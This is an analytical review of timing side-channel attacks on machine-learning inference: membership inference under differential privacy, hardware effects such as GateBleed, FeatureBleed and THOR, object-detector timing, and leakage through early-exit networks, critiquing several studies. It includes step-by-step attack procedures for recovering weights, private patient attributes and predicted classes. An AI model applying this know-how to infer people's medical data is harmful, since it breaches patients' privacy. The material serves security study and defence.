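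In multi-exit networks, running time is more directly linked to the prediction, because the point where the network stops depends on the confidence of its prediction. *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann) describes a side-channel attack on these networks that, according to Tian and colleagues, infers the predicted class.

Either kind of leak could harm a patient. An observer learns something about the diagnosis the clinic received if the running time depends on the prediction, and might get a hint of a disease the model missed if the time depends on the image.

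## Whether the timings reveal training data despite differential privacy

The attacks described so far target the image a user submits. Shukla and colleagues claim that running time can also reveal which images a provider used to train a model, even with differential privacy, a method meant to prevent this. Their experiment compares two models trained on different data but lacks the control that would show whether the training images caused the difference in timing.

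### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a model's training data contained a particular record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that a patient's scan was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. The attack is possible because many models fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so they classify the training examples correctly more often and with higher confidence.

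The usual method starts with shadow models, which the attacker trains on their own data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which images each shadow model was trained on, so they can train a classifier to recognize those images from how the model behaves, then apply it to the target. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) used this method with the power consumption of small chips instead of running time in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*.

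The attack's success depended heavily on overfitting. A network trained on 200 handwritten digits classified all of them correctly but only 70 percent of new digits, and the attack's area under the ROC curve was 0.79. With 5,000 training digits, the network classified 95 percent of new digits correctly, and the area fell to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### What differential privacy guarantees

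Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a randomised training procedure and M(D) the model it produces from dataset D. By the standard definition, which Ratliff and Vadhan (2024) give in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. A smaller ε, often called the privacy budget, means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails.

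Shukla and colleagues trained their private networks with Opacus, Meta's library for PyTorch. Opacus limits how much each training image can influence each weight update and adds random noise to the update.

The definition limits membership inference. If S is the set of models for which an attacker would answer "member", the attacker's rate of correct "member" answers is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. If the record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the attacker's accuracy is at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). With a negligible δ, this limit is 52 percent for an ε of 0.1, 73 percent for 1, 98 percent for 4 and 99.97 percent for 8, so a claim that a model is "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. Real attacks are often much less accurate than the limit.

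### Why the guarantee covers inference time

Processing a differentially private model cannot weaken the guarantee if the processing doesn't use the training data again. Suppose g is any such procedure. The result of g is in a set S exactly when the model is one that g maps into S. The inequality holds for the set of all such models, so it also holds for g's results. If g has randomness of its own, the same argument applies to each random outcome and therefore to their average.

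The time taken to classify an image depends on the finished weights, the image and the state of the machine. The weights and the image together determine the number of running-maximum updates. Even an attacker who has all the weights and also times the model can learn no more about a single training record than ε and δ allow.

The argument requires that the machine running the model hold no traces of the training data. Ratliff and Vadhan point out that the rule fails if a program's output can depend on the environment where it runs. For instance, a server that had just trained the model might still have training images in its cache. Copying the finished model to another machine would remove this problem.

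The standard guarantee does not cover the running time of a program that works on the private data directly, because it applies only to the program's output. Ratliff and Vadhan describe earlier attacks in which the running time of a database query revealed whether a record was present. In another attack, the time needed to generate random noise revealed its size, so an attacker could subtract it from the published answer. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) therefore uses a stricter definition, applying the inequality to the output and the running time together. A provider would need this stricter guarantee if outsiders could time the training, but Shukla and colleagues timed only finished models.

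### The overlap test

Their experiment uses a training set T and a set Q of 1,000 other images, 100 from each CIFAR-10 class. It has four steps:

1. Train model 1 on T with differential privacy.
2. Time model 1 on the images in Q, and train the profiling classifier to predict the class from these timings.
3. Train model 2 on T and Q together, again with differential privacy.
4. Time model 2 on the images in Q, and give these timings to the same classifier.

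The classifier's accuracy was 99.25 percent on new timings from model 1 and 82.32 percent on timings from model 2. The researchers then added only part of Q to the training data, from 10 to 90 percent in steps of ten. Accuracy fell by at least 10 percent each time, with no upward or downward trend. They conclude that a drop in accuracy can be a yes-or-no test of whether the training data included any of Q.

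Shukla and colleagues call this a membership inference attack in the preprint. In the journal version, they write in the introduction that the work does not include one, but later they again call such an attack feasible. Sanjaya and Mishra list the study among timing-based membership attacks.

### Why the drop does not show a breach

Shukla and colleagues argue that, under differential privacy, timings from a model trained on T should be indistinguishable from timings from a model trained on T and Q. But the definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and these differ in 1,000. Covering k records requires applying the inequality k times, which turns the factor e^ε into e^(kε) and also increases δ. For 1,000 images, the factor has 435 digits when ε is 1, and is about 22,000 even when ε is 0.01, which is far stricter than most private training. The guarantee therefore allows the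 two models to behave very differently.

The researchers explain what ε is, but neither version of the paper gives the value of ε or δ for their networks. Without these values, nobody can say what result would contradict the guarantee, even for a single image.

A bigger problem is that any retraining could cause the drop. Private training adds new random noise each time, so two models trained on the same images end up with different weights. Their feature maps and the numbers of updates in their pooling layers therefore differ too. A classifier fitted to one model's timings would probably do worse on the other's, whether or not the second model was trained on Q.

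The obvious control is to train another model on T alone and give its timings for Q to the same classifier. If accuracy again fell to about 82 percent, the drop would not show whether a model had been trained on Q. A second control would add 1,000 unrelated images to T instead of Q, to separate the effect of Q itself from the effect of a larger training set. Shukla and colleagues report neither control, so the false alarm rate of their yes-or-no test is unknown.

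The partial overlaps also point to retraining as the cause. At 10 percent overlap, model 2 had seen only about ten of the 100 images in each class. If a model's running time changed only on images it had trained on, about 90 of the 100 times in each row would stay the same, and accuracy should fall further as the overlap grows. The similar drop at every overlap suggests instead that each new model had different timings, whichever images it had trained on.

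A small shift would be enough. In the earlier model with evenly spaced class averages, accuracy would fall from 99.25 to 82.32 percent if all the times moved by about a third of the gap between neighbouring classes. With a gap of 10 microseconds, that is 3.4 microseconds, or less than half a percent of the time for one inference. A small change in the processor's clock speed between the two sets of measurements could cause a shift of this size. Timing model 1 again alongside model 2 would have ruled this out.

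The set-up also gives the attacker unusual knowledge, because they choose both T and Q, send them to the victim for training, and time a model that they know has not seen Q. Someone who wants to know whether a stranger's scan was in a hospital's training data has only the finished model. They would have to fit the classifier to timings from a shadow model, which would differ from the target's for the reasons above.

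Testing the guarantee itself would require many models, because the guarantee concerns probabilities over the random noise in training. One could train 1,000 small networks on T and another 1,000 on T plus a single image, then time all of them on that image. If ε is 1, a rule that flags 1 percent of the networks trained without the image may flag at most about 2.7 percent of those trained with it. A clearly higher rate would mean a mistake in the private training or the experiment.

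### Other attempts to infer membership from running time

A more direct test compares the timings of members and non-members on the same model, so that retraining cannot explain the difference. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) describes an attack of this kind on YOLO, a network that finds objects in photographs. The researchers timed YOLO on 2,000 images from its training data and 2,000 from the same collection that it had not trained on. The attack is meant to determine whether a whole set of images was in the training data, which could matter to someone whose photo archive a company had used without permission. Differential privacy for single records does not guarantee that the use of a whole set stays hidden.

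*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a multi-exit language model that can stop after 12 of its 24 layers. The model tends to stop early on sentences from its training data because it is more confident about them. The attacker's program shares a processor core with the model and times its own use of the core's matrix-multiplication unit, which responds slowly after sitting idle. The attack correctly identified 78 percent of the sentences that were in the training data and 84 percent of those that were not, for an overall accuracy of 81 percent.

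The researchers write that differential privacy does not stop this attack, but they report no test on a model trained with it. The trained weights and the input determine whether the model stops early, so the privacy guarantee covers that decision too. If the model had been trained with differential privacy at an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, no attack could have averaged more than 73 percent accuracy on randomly chosen records.

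Models that do the same work for every input seem to reveal less through their total running time. In *TranScope* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), the running times of GPT and BERT language models differed by less than 1.2 percent between familiar and unfamiliar text. Its attack relies on the processor's event counters instead. The attack tests whether a text resembles the training data, for example by comparing film reviews with random sequences of words. This is easier than telling whether the model trained on a particular review.

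Max pooling may be a poor place to look for signs of membership in the training data. In Sanjaya and Mishra's power measurements, members and non-members generally differed most near the end of the computation, where the network determines the class. The pooling layers in Shukla and colleagues' own network come much earlier.

### What private training leaves exposed

Class leakage, by contrast, persists after private training. Shukla and colleagues retrained all six of their networks with Opacus and repeated the t-tests on the Xeon machine. The table gives the share of class pairs that running time could distinguish:

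| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, private | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom network | 93% | 93% | 85% | 87% |
| AlexNet | 64% | 73% | 65% | 79% |
| SqueezeNet | 64% | 80% | 74% | 84% |
| DenseNet121 | 73% | 69% | 71% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | 56% | 96% | 86% | 91% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 84% | 55% | 61% |

The share rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, but this is weak evidence that private training worsens the leak. The counts may include drift. The preprint used a different test, and there the private ResNet50 had the lowest share of the six on CIFAR-10 (69 percent) instead of the highest. Opacus also does not support batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet50 and DenseNet121 use, so the private versions of these two networks probably had slightly different layers.

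The attack guessed the class correctly 99.2 percent of the time on the private custom network and 99.35 percent on the ordinary one. As before, the attack's classifier may have recognised individual images rather than classes. Rewriting the pooling loop cut its accuracy on the private network to 13.2 percent, so most of the signal again came from max pooling.

Class leakage is compatible with differential privacy, which protects training records rather than users' queries. Write time(m, x) for the time that model m takes on image x. Differential privacy limits the difference between time(M(D), x) and time(M(D′), x), where M(D) is the model trained on dataset D, and D′ differs from D in one record. Class leakage is a difference between time(m, x) and time(m, x′), the times the same model takes on two different images. A clinic's scan is usually not in the training data, and no choice of ε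 would make the server take equally long on a healthy scan and a diseased one.

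## Processors whose speed depends on the numbers they process

A program without data-dependent branches can still run faster on some images than on others, because the processor may handle some numbers faster. This can happen because the processor lowers its clock frequency when it draws too much power, or because it does less work on zeros. Some processors also switch off an idle matrix unit, which then takes time to turn back on.

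### Clock speed that follows power use

A wire in a processor uses energy mainly when it switches between 0 and 1. Multiplying random numbers makes far more wires switch than multiplying the same number over and over. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* that changing the values in a matrix multiplication can notably change a GPU's power consumption, even if the matrices stay the same size. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that power fell steeply when a matrix held one repeated value instead of random entries.

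The numbers being processed affect running time once the chip reaches its power limit. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 lowers its clock frequency when a program would otherwise exceed that limit. Ujeniya reports in a blog post that matrix multiplication ran slowest on random data and fastest on constant data, because the GPU's average frequency was lower for random data.

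Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues published the best-known attack of this kind, Hertzbleed, in 2022. It recovers secret data from ordinary Intel and AMD processors by timing them, without measuring power directly. It is slow, at about 10 bits per hour, and it stops working if the server's operator switches off Turbo Boost, which raises an Intel processor's clock frequency when there is power to spare.

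Clock frequency might explain why the running times of even convolution layers differed between some pairs of classes in the PyTorch study. If Shukla and colleagues timed one class after another, the processor could have settled at a slightly different frequency for each class over thousands of similar images. This is only a guess, because a program on a single core rarely pushes a server processor to its power limit. A single classification of less than a millisecond would probably end before the frequency changed much.

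### Zeros and Intel's matrix unit

Any number times zero is zero, so a processor can save time by skipping these multiplications (zero-skipping). ReLU produces many zeros, and the share of zeros among a layer's outputs is called its activation sparsity. If sparsity differs between classes of input and the processor is faster on zeros, running time will depend on the class.

A chip saves both time and energy if it skips a zero and moves straight on to the next number. If it instead leaves a multiplier idle for one cycle while the others work, it saves only energy.

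The clearest timing evidence comes from Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*. They studied Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit in each core of recent Xeon server processors. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications ran faster when the matrices contained more zeros:

| Share of zeros | Average time in clock cycles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54,005 |
| 50% | 45,953 |
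| 100% | 38,747 |

The difference persisted with Turbo Boost off and the processor's frequency fixed, which rules out Hertzbleed's mechanism. But Dizani and colleagues could measure the difference clearly only when the unit had been idle beforehand, whereas a unit that skipped zeros should do so whenever it runs.

They also found signs that the matrix unit has its own clock, which speeds up in steps after a pause. With the processor fixed at 2 GHz, the unit seemed to run at 1 GHz and then 1.3 GHz before reaching 2 GHz. The length of this warm-up depended on the numbers the unit was multiplying, so zeros may shorten the warm-up rather than the multiplications. The researchers suggest only a "zero-skipping-like mechanism".

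Their attack uses the difference to find out which of a model's weights are zero. The attacker runs a program on the same server, sends inputs to a network with a single layer and times its responses. A nonzero input adds time only if the weight it meets is also nonzero. The attack works as follows:

1. Time an input of all zeros and an input with no zeros, and use the difference to set a threshold.
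2. Time a random pattern of zeros and nonzero numbers, then the reverse pattern.
3. If the two times differ by more than the threshold, take the slower pattern and record which positions were zero and which were not.
4. Repeat many times. Positions with a nonzero weight will be nonzero in the slower pattern more often than not, while positions with a zero weight will be zero about half the time.

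The attack correctly recovered 60 percent of 64 weights in five minutes and all of them in 50. It reveals part of the provider's model but nothing about a user's image.

### FeatureBleed: private data that the server adds

Many services add their own data to a client's query. For example, an insurer might submit a patient's identification number to a hospital's server, which looks up the diagnosis, passes it to the model, and returns a coverage decision. The insurer never sees the diagnosis, but the diagnosis changes the numbers inside the network, including how many are zero, so it may change the response time.

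Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREBLEED*, built an attack on this arrangement. Their attacker is a legitimate client with hard-label black-box access, who needs no account on the server and times only their own queries. The server adds exactly one private attribute to each query. The attacker also has records from the same population that the model was not trained on. They proceed in three steps:

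1. Query the service about people whose private attribute they know, and record the response times.
2. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict the attribute from the response time, the inputs the attacker knows and the label the service returns.
3. Time a query about the target and apply the classifier.

Asher and colleagues report that running times for different classes typically differ by 20,000 to 30,000 clock cycles, or about 7 to 10 microseconds at 3 GHz. They tested the attack on an Nvidia A100 GPU, on AMX and on AVX, Intel's older instructions for processing several numbers at once.

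On Texas-100X, a collection of hospital records, the attack's average accuracy in identifying which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone was 70.3 percent on the A100, 61.06 percent on AMX and 60.98 percent on AVX, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. On OrganAMNIST, a set of CT images, its accuracy in identifying which of 11 organs a scan showed was 25.09 percent, compared with 9 percent for guessing.

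Asher and colleagues list accuracies for seven of the 11 organs, from 11.60 percent for the bladder to 56.08 percent for the heart. Even if the attack never recognised the other four, the plain average over all 11 would be 27.2 percent, which is higher than the average they report. Either the reported average is weighted in some way, or one of the figures is wrong.

A more serious problem is that the study does not show how much of the accuracy comes from timing. The classifier also uses the patient's known attributes and the returned label, and the study reports no result for it without the times. The highest listed accuracies were 98.98 percent for Caesarean sections and 97.77 percent for prostate surgery, while accuracy for surgery on blood vessels was only 23.83 percent. If the known attributes included sex and age, a classifier could do well on the first two procedures without the times.

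The effect of network size offers more direct evidence about timing, because Asher and colleagues also report Cohen's d for each network. For networks with four layers, they found:

| Neurons per layer | Cohen's d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 50.1% |
| 64 | 0.20 | 53.1% |
| 128 | 0.56 | 63.4% |
| 256 | 0.48 | 61.6% |
| 512 | 4.78 | 99.4% |

The accuracy of the smallest network suggests that this test had only two classes. The signal falls slightly between 128 and 256 neurons and then increases tenfold, which does not fit Asher and colleagues' conclusion that it grows linearly with width. The jump could mean that the widest network ran different library code or used memory differently. With 128 neurons per layer, accuracy rose from 50.9 percent with two layers to 70.4 percent with five, then fell to 67.9 percent with seven.

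### Is zero-skipping the cause?

Asher and colleagues attribute the gaps on all three chips to zero-skipping. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings, according to the study, but the published evidence that zero-skipping is the cause is uneven.

On AMX, the researchers measured 12 nanojoules per operation for matrices of zeros and 15 for matrices with no zeros. The gap remained when they locked the processor's frequency, and they take this as confirmation of zero-skipping. The gap shows that zeros save energy, as one would expect on almost any chip since fewer wires switch, but it doesn't show that they save time.

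The timings from *THOR* are better evidence, but they suggest a much smaller effect. Asher and colleagues give an example of two surgical procedures whose activation sparsity differs by 4 percent. The largest network in their size test has about a million weights. One AMX instruction can handle 1,024 weights, so a single patient's record takes roughly 1,000 instructions. Dizani and colleagues found a difference of about 15,300 cycles between all zeros and no zeros over that many instructions. A difference of four percentage points would then save about 600 cycles, less than a thirtieth of the 20,000-cycle gap. The main tests may have used larger networks or processed many records at once, but Asher and colleagues do not say so.

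Asher and colleagues report that the running time of matrix multiplications on the A100 differed by 10,000 cycles on average depending on the numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, describes a similar effect on Nvidia's newer B300, where changing only the values altered the time of some matrix multiplications by 16 to 39 percent. The report does not attribute this to zero-skipping, because power use, clock frequency or memory could also be responsible. It also cites an earlier study of the A100 in which running time stayed constant as long as the chip did not slow down to limit its power use.

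There is no separate test of whether zeros make AVX instructions faster. The attack's accuracy shows only that the classifier could predict the attribute from all its inputs together.

Max pooling could also have contributed to the timing differences between organs on Intel processors, though Asher and colleagues do not say whether their convolutional networks had pooling layers. One of the largest gaps they show, up to 30,000 cycles, is between left and right kidneys, which look roughly like mirror images. As noted earlier, an image and its reflection can cause different numbers of running-maximum updates. Their activations could also differ in sparsity, since filters may not respond equally to both.

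A tester could help separate these causes by timing the same multiplication on zeros, on one repeated nonzero number and on random numbers, with the unit already warmed up. Like zeros, a repeated nonzero number keeps power use low, but it gives the processor nothing to skip. If the multiplication ran faster only on zeros, zero-skipping would be the likely cause.

### Whether the timings crossed a network

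Asher and colleagues write that they took all measurements "remotely", but they do not describe the network, distance or jitter, or say how many queries each prediction required. They argue that the attack would work at a distance because its timing gaps are about a hundred times larger than the 50 to 400 cycles they attribute to earlier remote attacks, including GateBleed. GateBleed's measurements show delays of up to 20,000 cycles, so the comparison is wrong for that attack.

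By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a gap of 10 microseconds takes many repeated timings, especially over the internet. An insurer can repeat a query about the same patient, which averages out network noise but not the differences between patients who had the same operation. The attacker would also have to average out the variable time it takes to look up the private attribute in a database.

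### GateBleed: a matrix unit that falls asleep

Power gating cuts power to unused parts of a chip. Kalyanapu and colleagues found power gating in the AMX unit by timing a single multiplication after pauses of different lengths. The multiplication took about 50 cycles if the unit had just been in use. After longer pauses, it took 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles, as the unit powered down in stages.

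The evidence is much stronger for this cause than for zero-skipping. The stages remained when the researchers varied the clock frequency, the processor's sleep settings, its power limit and the numbers in the matrices. The processor's power consumption also fell in steps, from 142.08 to 138.49 watts, as the pauses grew longer.

The delay depends on when a program last used the unit, not on the numbers it multiplied. An ordinary image classifier that uses the unit in the same layers for every image would leave much the same timing trace each time. The delay reveals something about the input only if the input determines whether, or for how long, the program runs matrix multiplications.

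Kalyanapu and colleagues searched popular machine learning libraries for such decisions and listed more than a dozen. Some programs, such as the Hugging Face version of the language model Mixtral, choose which of several subnetworks, called experts, will process an input. The image classifiers BranchyNet and MSDNet stop early when their confidence is high. Other programs do less work when they reuse stored results from an earlier prompt, so a shorter delay might reveal that someone has submitted the prompt before.

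One entry on the list, PyTorch's AdaptiveLogSoftmax, comes close to leaking the predicted class. It groups the classes into clusters and does a different amount of work for each, so the state of the matrix unit might reveal which cluster the answer belongs to. But in a 2026 follow-up, Kalyanapu and colleagues call such code "necessary, not sufficient" for an attack. They tested their own small models rather than every library on the list.

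They consider three kinds of observer. The first is a client who times their own queries, and the second is someone on the network who times other people's. The third shares a processor core with the model, as in the membership attack described earlier. If this observer's own matrix multiplications run fast, the model has recently used the core's matrix unit.

In most cases, only the third observer needs power gating, because a model that skips half its layers finishes sooner on any processor. A provider can hide the difference in running time by adding idle instructions to the shorter path, but the matrix unit still powers down while those instructions run.

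Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a six-layer digit classifier that could stop after its second layer, with both paths adjusted to take the same total time. Their program identified the path correctly in 99.72 percent of 20,000 trials. In a language model with a large and a small expert, accuracy depended on how much their depths differed:

| Difference in layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
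| 5 | 90% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

With two possible experts, 46 percent is no better than chance. In the follow-up, the researchers explain that they deliberately made the model send training sentences mostly to the small expert. They describe the 100 percent result and their 81 percent accuracy at identifying training sentences as upper bounds for their set-up.

In a different test, they also measured the delay across a busy network. A program on the server used the matrix unit only if a secret bit was 1, and a computer one network hop away read the bit from the response time, at about 15 seconds per bit. The result shows that a wake-up delay of thousands of cycles can survive network noise, but not that a distant observer could tell which expert or exit a model had used.

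### How these signals compare with the pooling branch

The time differences are similar in size, although they measure different things. The figures below are cycle counts converted to time at 3 GHz, except the range for max pooling, which comes from the earlier calculation for two strongly contrasting images at 4 GHz.

| Signal | Time difference | Observer in the tests | What the observer learns |
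|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling branch | 1.6–32 µs per image | Timer in the victim's code, or an ordinary account on the server | The class of a batch of images |
| FeatureBleed | 7–10 µs between classes | A client (network not described) | A private attribute added by the server |
| GateBleed | Up to 7 µs per wake-up | A program on the same core | Which parts of the model ran |
| THOR | 5 µs per 1,000 multiplications | A program on the same server | Which weights are zero |

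The pooling branch requires the least unusual set-up on the victim's side, since it affects an ordinary classifier on an ordinary processor. But the published attack requires an account on the server and a victim who submits images of only one class. FeatureBleed requires neither, and its attacker can choose whom to ask about and how often. However, it works only if the service adds a private attribute that changes the running time and the attacker has enough labelled examples to learn the pattern.

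GateBleed and THOR both require a processor with an AMX matrix unit. THOR's signal appears clearly only after the unit has been idle, so a busy server that keeps its matrix units running would hide it. GateBleed's observer would also find few slow multiplications on such a server, because other clients' queries would keep the matrix units active.

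## Inference programs that do more work for some inputs

The timing differences described so far come mostly from programs that run the same operations on every image. Other inference programs run more operations for some inputs than for others. An object detector compares more boxes when a picture is crowded, a multi-exit network stops early when its confidence is high enough, and a language model keeps generating text until its answer is complete. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) groups all three together because the amount of computation depends on the input's content as well as its size.

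Programs that do more work for some inputs produce much larger time differences than a single branch does. A mispredicted jump adds about five nanoseconds. In the multi-exit networks that Tian and colleagues timed on a GPU, the two closest neighbouring exits were 0.26 milliseconds apart, about 52,000 times as long. By the earlier sample-size formula, an observer with 1 millisecond of network noise needs about 270 timings per class to detect that gap, compared with 45,000 for a gap of 20 microseconds.

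Constant-time operators would not remove these differences. Even if every layer took the same time on every image, a program would still finish sooner on images for which it ran only half the layers.

Gu and colleagues mainly survey attacks that use crafted inputs to make a service slow or unavailable. They treat timing leakage separately because an observer can learn from the variation in running time that ordinary inputs cause.

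### How object detectors remove duplicate boxes

An object detector such as YOLO uses a neural network to propose many rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain an object. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so a routine called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates.

It measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two 10×10 boxes, one shifted sideways by two units, share 80 units of area and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. The common version of the routine works as follows:

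1. Discard every box whose score is below a threshold.
2. Move the box with the highest score to the output.
3. Compare it with each remaining box, and delete those whose IoU with it reaches a second threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain.

Suppose that a picture has o objects with b boxes each, or B = ob boxes in total, and that boxes of different objects do not overlap. Each round then deletes the boxes of one object, and the total number of comparisons is

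B(o + 1)/2 − o.

The routine makes 19 comparisons for one object with 20 boxes and 295 for five such objects. If no two boxes overlap enough for one to be deleted, it makes B(B − 1)/2 comparisons for B boxes, which is why Gu and colleagues describe the amount of computation as roughly quadratic in the number of boxes.

### What the YOLOv3 timings reveal

*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* timed YOLOv3's neural network and its suppression routine separately on 1,500 photographs with up to 50 objects each. The network took about the same time on every photograph, but suppression took longer when there were more objects and boxes.

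A client cannot time suppression separately, but can estimate how long it takes. An all-black image contains no objects, so nearly all its running time comes from the network. The researchers timed black images of 78 different sizes to work out how the network's time depends on image size, then subtracted the network's time from the total time for a real photograph. The estimates remained close when a client sent the images to a server over a virtual private network.

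For photographs cropped to a single object, the number of boxes and the suppression time had a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the images rank in the same order on both measures. An attacker can enlarge the signal by tiling, or repeating the object many times in one image. With k copies, one extra box per copy adds k(k + 1)/2 comparisons, or 1,225 for a 7×7 grid. The correlation rose only to 0.90 with that grid, perhaps because resizing the tiled image stops the detector from finding every copy.

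The number of boxes also reflects the detector's confidence, because a clearer object produces more boxes that pass the first threshold. The researchers used this to hide objects from the detector. In each round, their program made 20 slightly altered versions of an object, tiled and timed them, and adjusted the object towards the versions the detector processed fastest. On 280 images, it hid objects with smaller changes than those needed by a similar program that used only the detector's answers.

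In the training-data test mentioned earlier, the researchers tiled each photograph 5×5. Suppression took at least 75 seconds on 6.8 percent of the photographs in the training data and on 2.9 percent of the others. A slow run is therefore weak evidence that any one photograph was in the training data. An attacker who knew both rates would need a set of about 300 photographs to tell, with 95 percent accuracy, whether the whole set was in the training data.

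Running times of over a minute come from tiled images and a slow version of the routine. Gu and colleagues note that the actual running time depends on whether the software keeps only the highest-scoring boxes and processes many at once. An eavesdropper cannot tile someone else's picture, so the untiled results are more relevant to the clinic.

None of these experiments inferred a class, and ten sheep and ten people could produce the same number of boxes. But if a detector marks suspicious spots on medical scans, a scan with no candidate boxes needs almost no suppression, so the running time might reveal whether the detector found anything. In that case, the number of boxes would be close to a diagnosis. The study did not test medical images.

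### Why an early exit depends on the class

Each exit of a multi-exit network is a small classifier, and the program usually stops at the first one whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. The program tends to stop earlier on inputs from classes that are easier to recognise.

Kannan and colleagues give an example from a network that recognises spoken words. The network stopped at its first exit for 61.61 percent of its "on" predictions and 33.44 percent of its "off" predictions. Its average confidence was 0.83 for "on" and 0.76 for "off", and the same threshold applied to both.

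If the two words are equally common, an observer who guesses "on" after every early exit and "off" otherwise is right 64 percent of the time. With ten inputs that have the same prediction, the observer could guess "on" if at least five exit early and "off" otherwise, and would be right about 82 percent of the time if the exits are otherwise independent.

The attack by Kannan and colleagues uses such groups, because consecutive readings from a sensor often have the same label. Their sensor runs the first layers and contacts a server only if it needs to run the rest, so an observer can tell which exit was used by whether the sensor sends encrypted data, without timing anything. Across ten tasks, an attacker who knew the model identified the most common prediction in a group 1.85 times as often as guessing would, and an attacker who didn't know the model did so 1.56 times as often.

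### Timing adaptive networks from a distance

Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) used response times instead in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*. The observer is a client of the service who is on the same computer network as the victim and knows when the victim submits an image. In another profiling attack, the observer trains a small neural network on response times for their own labelled images, then times the server's answer to the victim's encrypted request.

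The researchers tested six adaptive networks. Two have early exits. Two others, RANet and MSDNet, pass difficult images on to larger parts of the model. SkipNet and BlockDrop leave out blocks of layers that an image does not seem to need. The server was either on the same local network or in a Google data centre about 700 miles away. For photographs of skin moles, half benign and half malignant, the observer's accuracy was:

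| Network | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110 (not adaptive) | 47–50% | Not reported |
| Branchy-AlexNet (early exits) | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| SDNet (early exits) | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| RANet | 72.3% | 68.8% |
| MSDNet | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| SkipNet | 54.6% | 59.7% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. SDNet and SkipNet leaked slightly more over the internet, even though attacking over the internet should have been harder, so differences of a few percentage points between the two columns probably mean little.

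In the first row, the response times of AlexNet and VGG-16 did not help the observer even on a local network, although both models use max pooling. Either pooling leaked little on that server, which had an Apple processor, or noise hid the leak. Round trips on the local network took between 0.5 and 1.8 milliseconds, a range many times wider than the pooling differences calculated earlier.

Accuracy varied widely between images, which the averages do not show. The researchers grouped the images by response time and measured accuracy in each group. Over the internet, the fastest group for RANet contained 23 percent of the images, and the observer classified 86 percent of them correctly. Most images in this group showed benign moles, because all four early-exit and cascade networks recognised benign moles sooner than malignant ones.

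With a stricter exit threshold, fewer images leave early but their times reveal more. In a strict setting, MSDNet's fastest group contained 3.7 percent of the images on the local network, and the observer got every one right. In a relaxed setting, the group contained 49 percent, and the observer's accuracy within it fell to 67 percent. The strict setting also raised MSDNet's own accuracy to 87.0 percent, compared with 83.3 percent in the relaxed setting.

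In a real clinic, fewer than half of the moles would be malignant. In RANet's internet test, about 41 percent of benign moles and 6 percent of malignant ones fell into the fastest group, assuming that the observer guessed "benign" for everything in that group. If 5 percent of patients had a malignant mole, a fast response would lower the chance of malignancy to 0.8 percent and a slower one would raise it to 7.7 percent. The observer would learn something about each patient, but most patients with slower responses would still have benign moles.

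Two details of the experiment may make the attack look better than it would be on a single request. The researchers averaged five timings per image on the local network and ten over the internet when they built the reference data. If they also averaged the timings for the test images, the attack would be less reliable with only one timing. Their observer, like the one in the PyTorch study, guesses the image's true class rather than the class the network predicted.

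With more classes, response time revealed less about most images. For CIFAR-10, identifying the class from BlockDrop's response times was 25.9 percent accurate on the local network and 17.1 percent accurate over the internet, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. But accuracy was 98.9 percent on the local network for one group containing 4.8 percent of the images, and 76.1 percent over the internet for a group of similar size.

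### Networks trained to leak through their exits

In Tian and colleagues' attack, an enclave or a contract keeps the provider from looking at the data. The provider trains the network so that a chosen property determines which exit an input takes.

The provider starts with an ordinary multi-exit network and picks one exit for images with the property. Further training makes the network confident about those images at that exit and unsure about them at all earlier ones. It does the reverse for images without the property, so they tend to leave at other exits. The training is designed to preserve the network's answers, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

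Results varied by property. In a face-recognition network, 96 percent of the images that left at the chosen exit showed white men, and 79 percent of the images of white men left there. For adenosis, a benign condition in a set of breast-tissue images, the figures were only 43 and 54 percent. The researchers suggest that adenosis is harder to single out because telling tissue subtypes apart is more complex than the network's task of separating benign from malignant samples.

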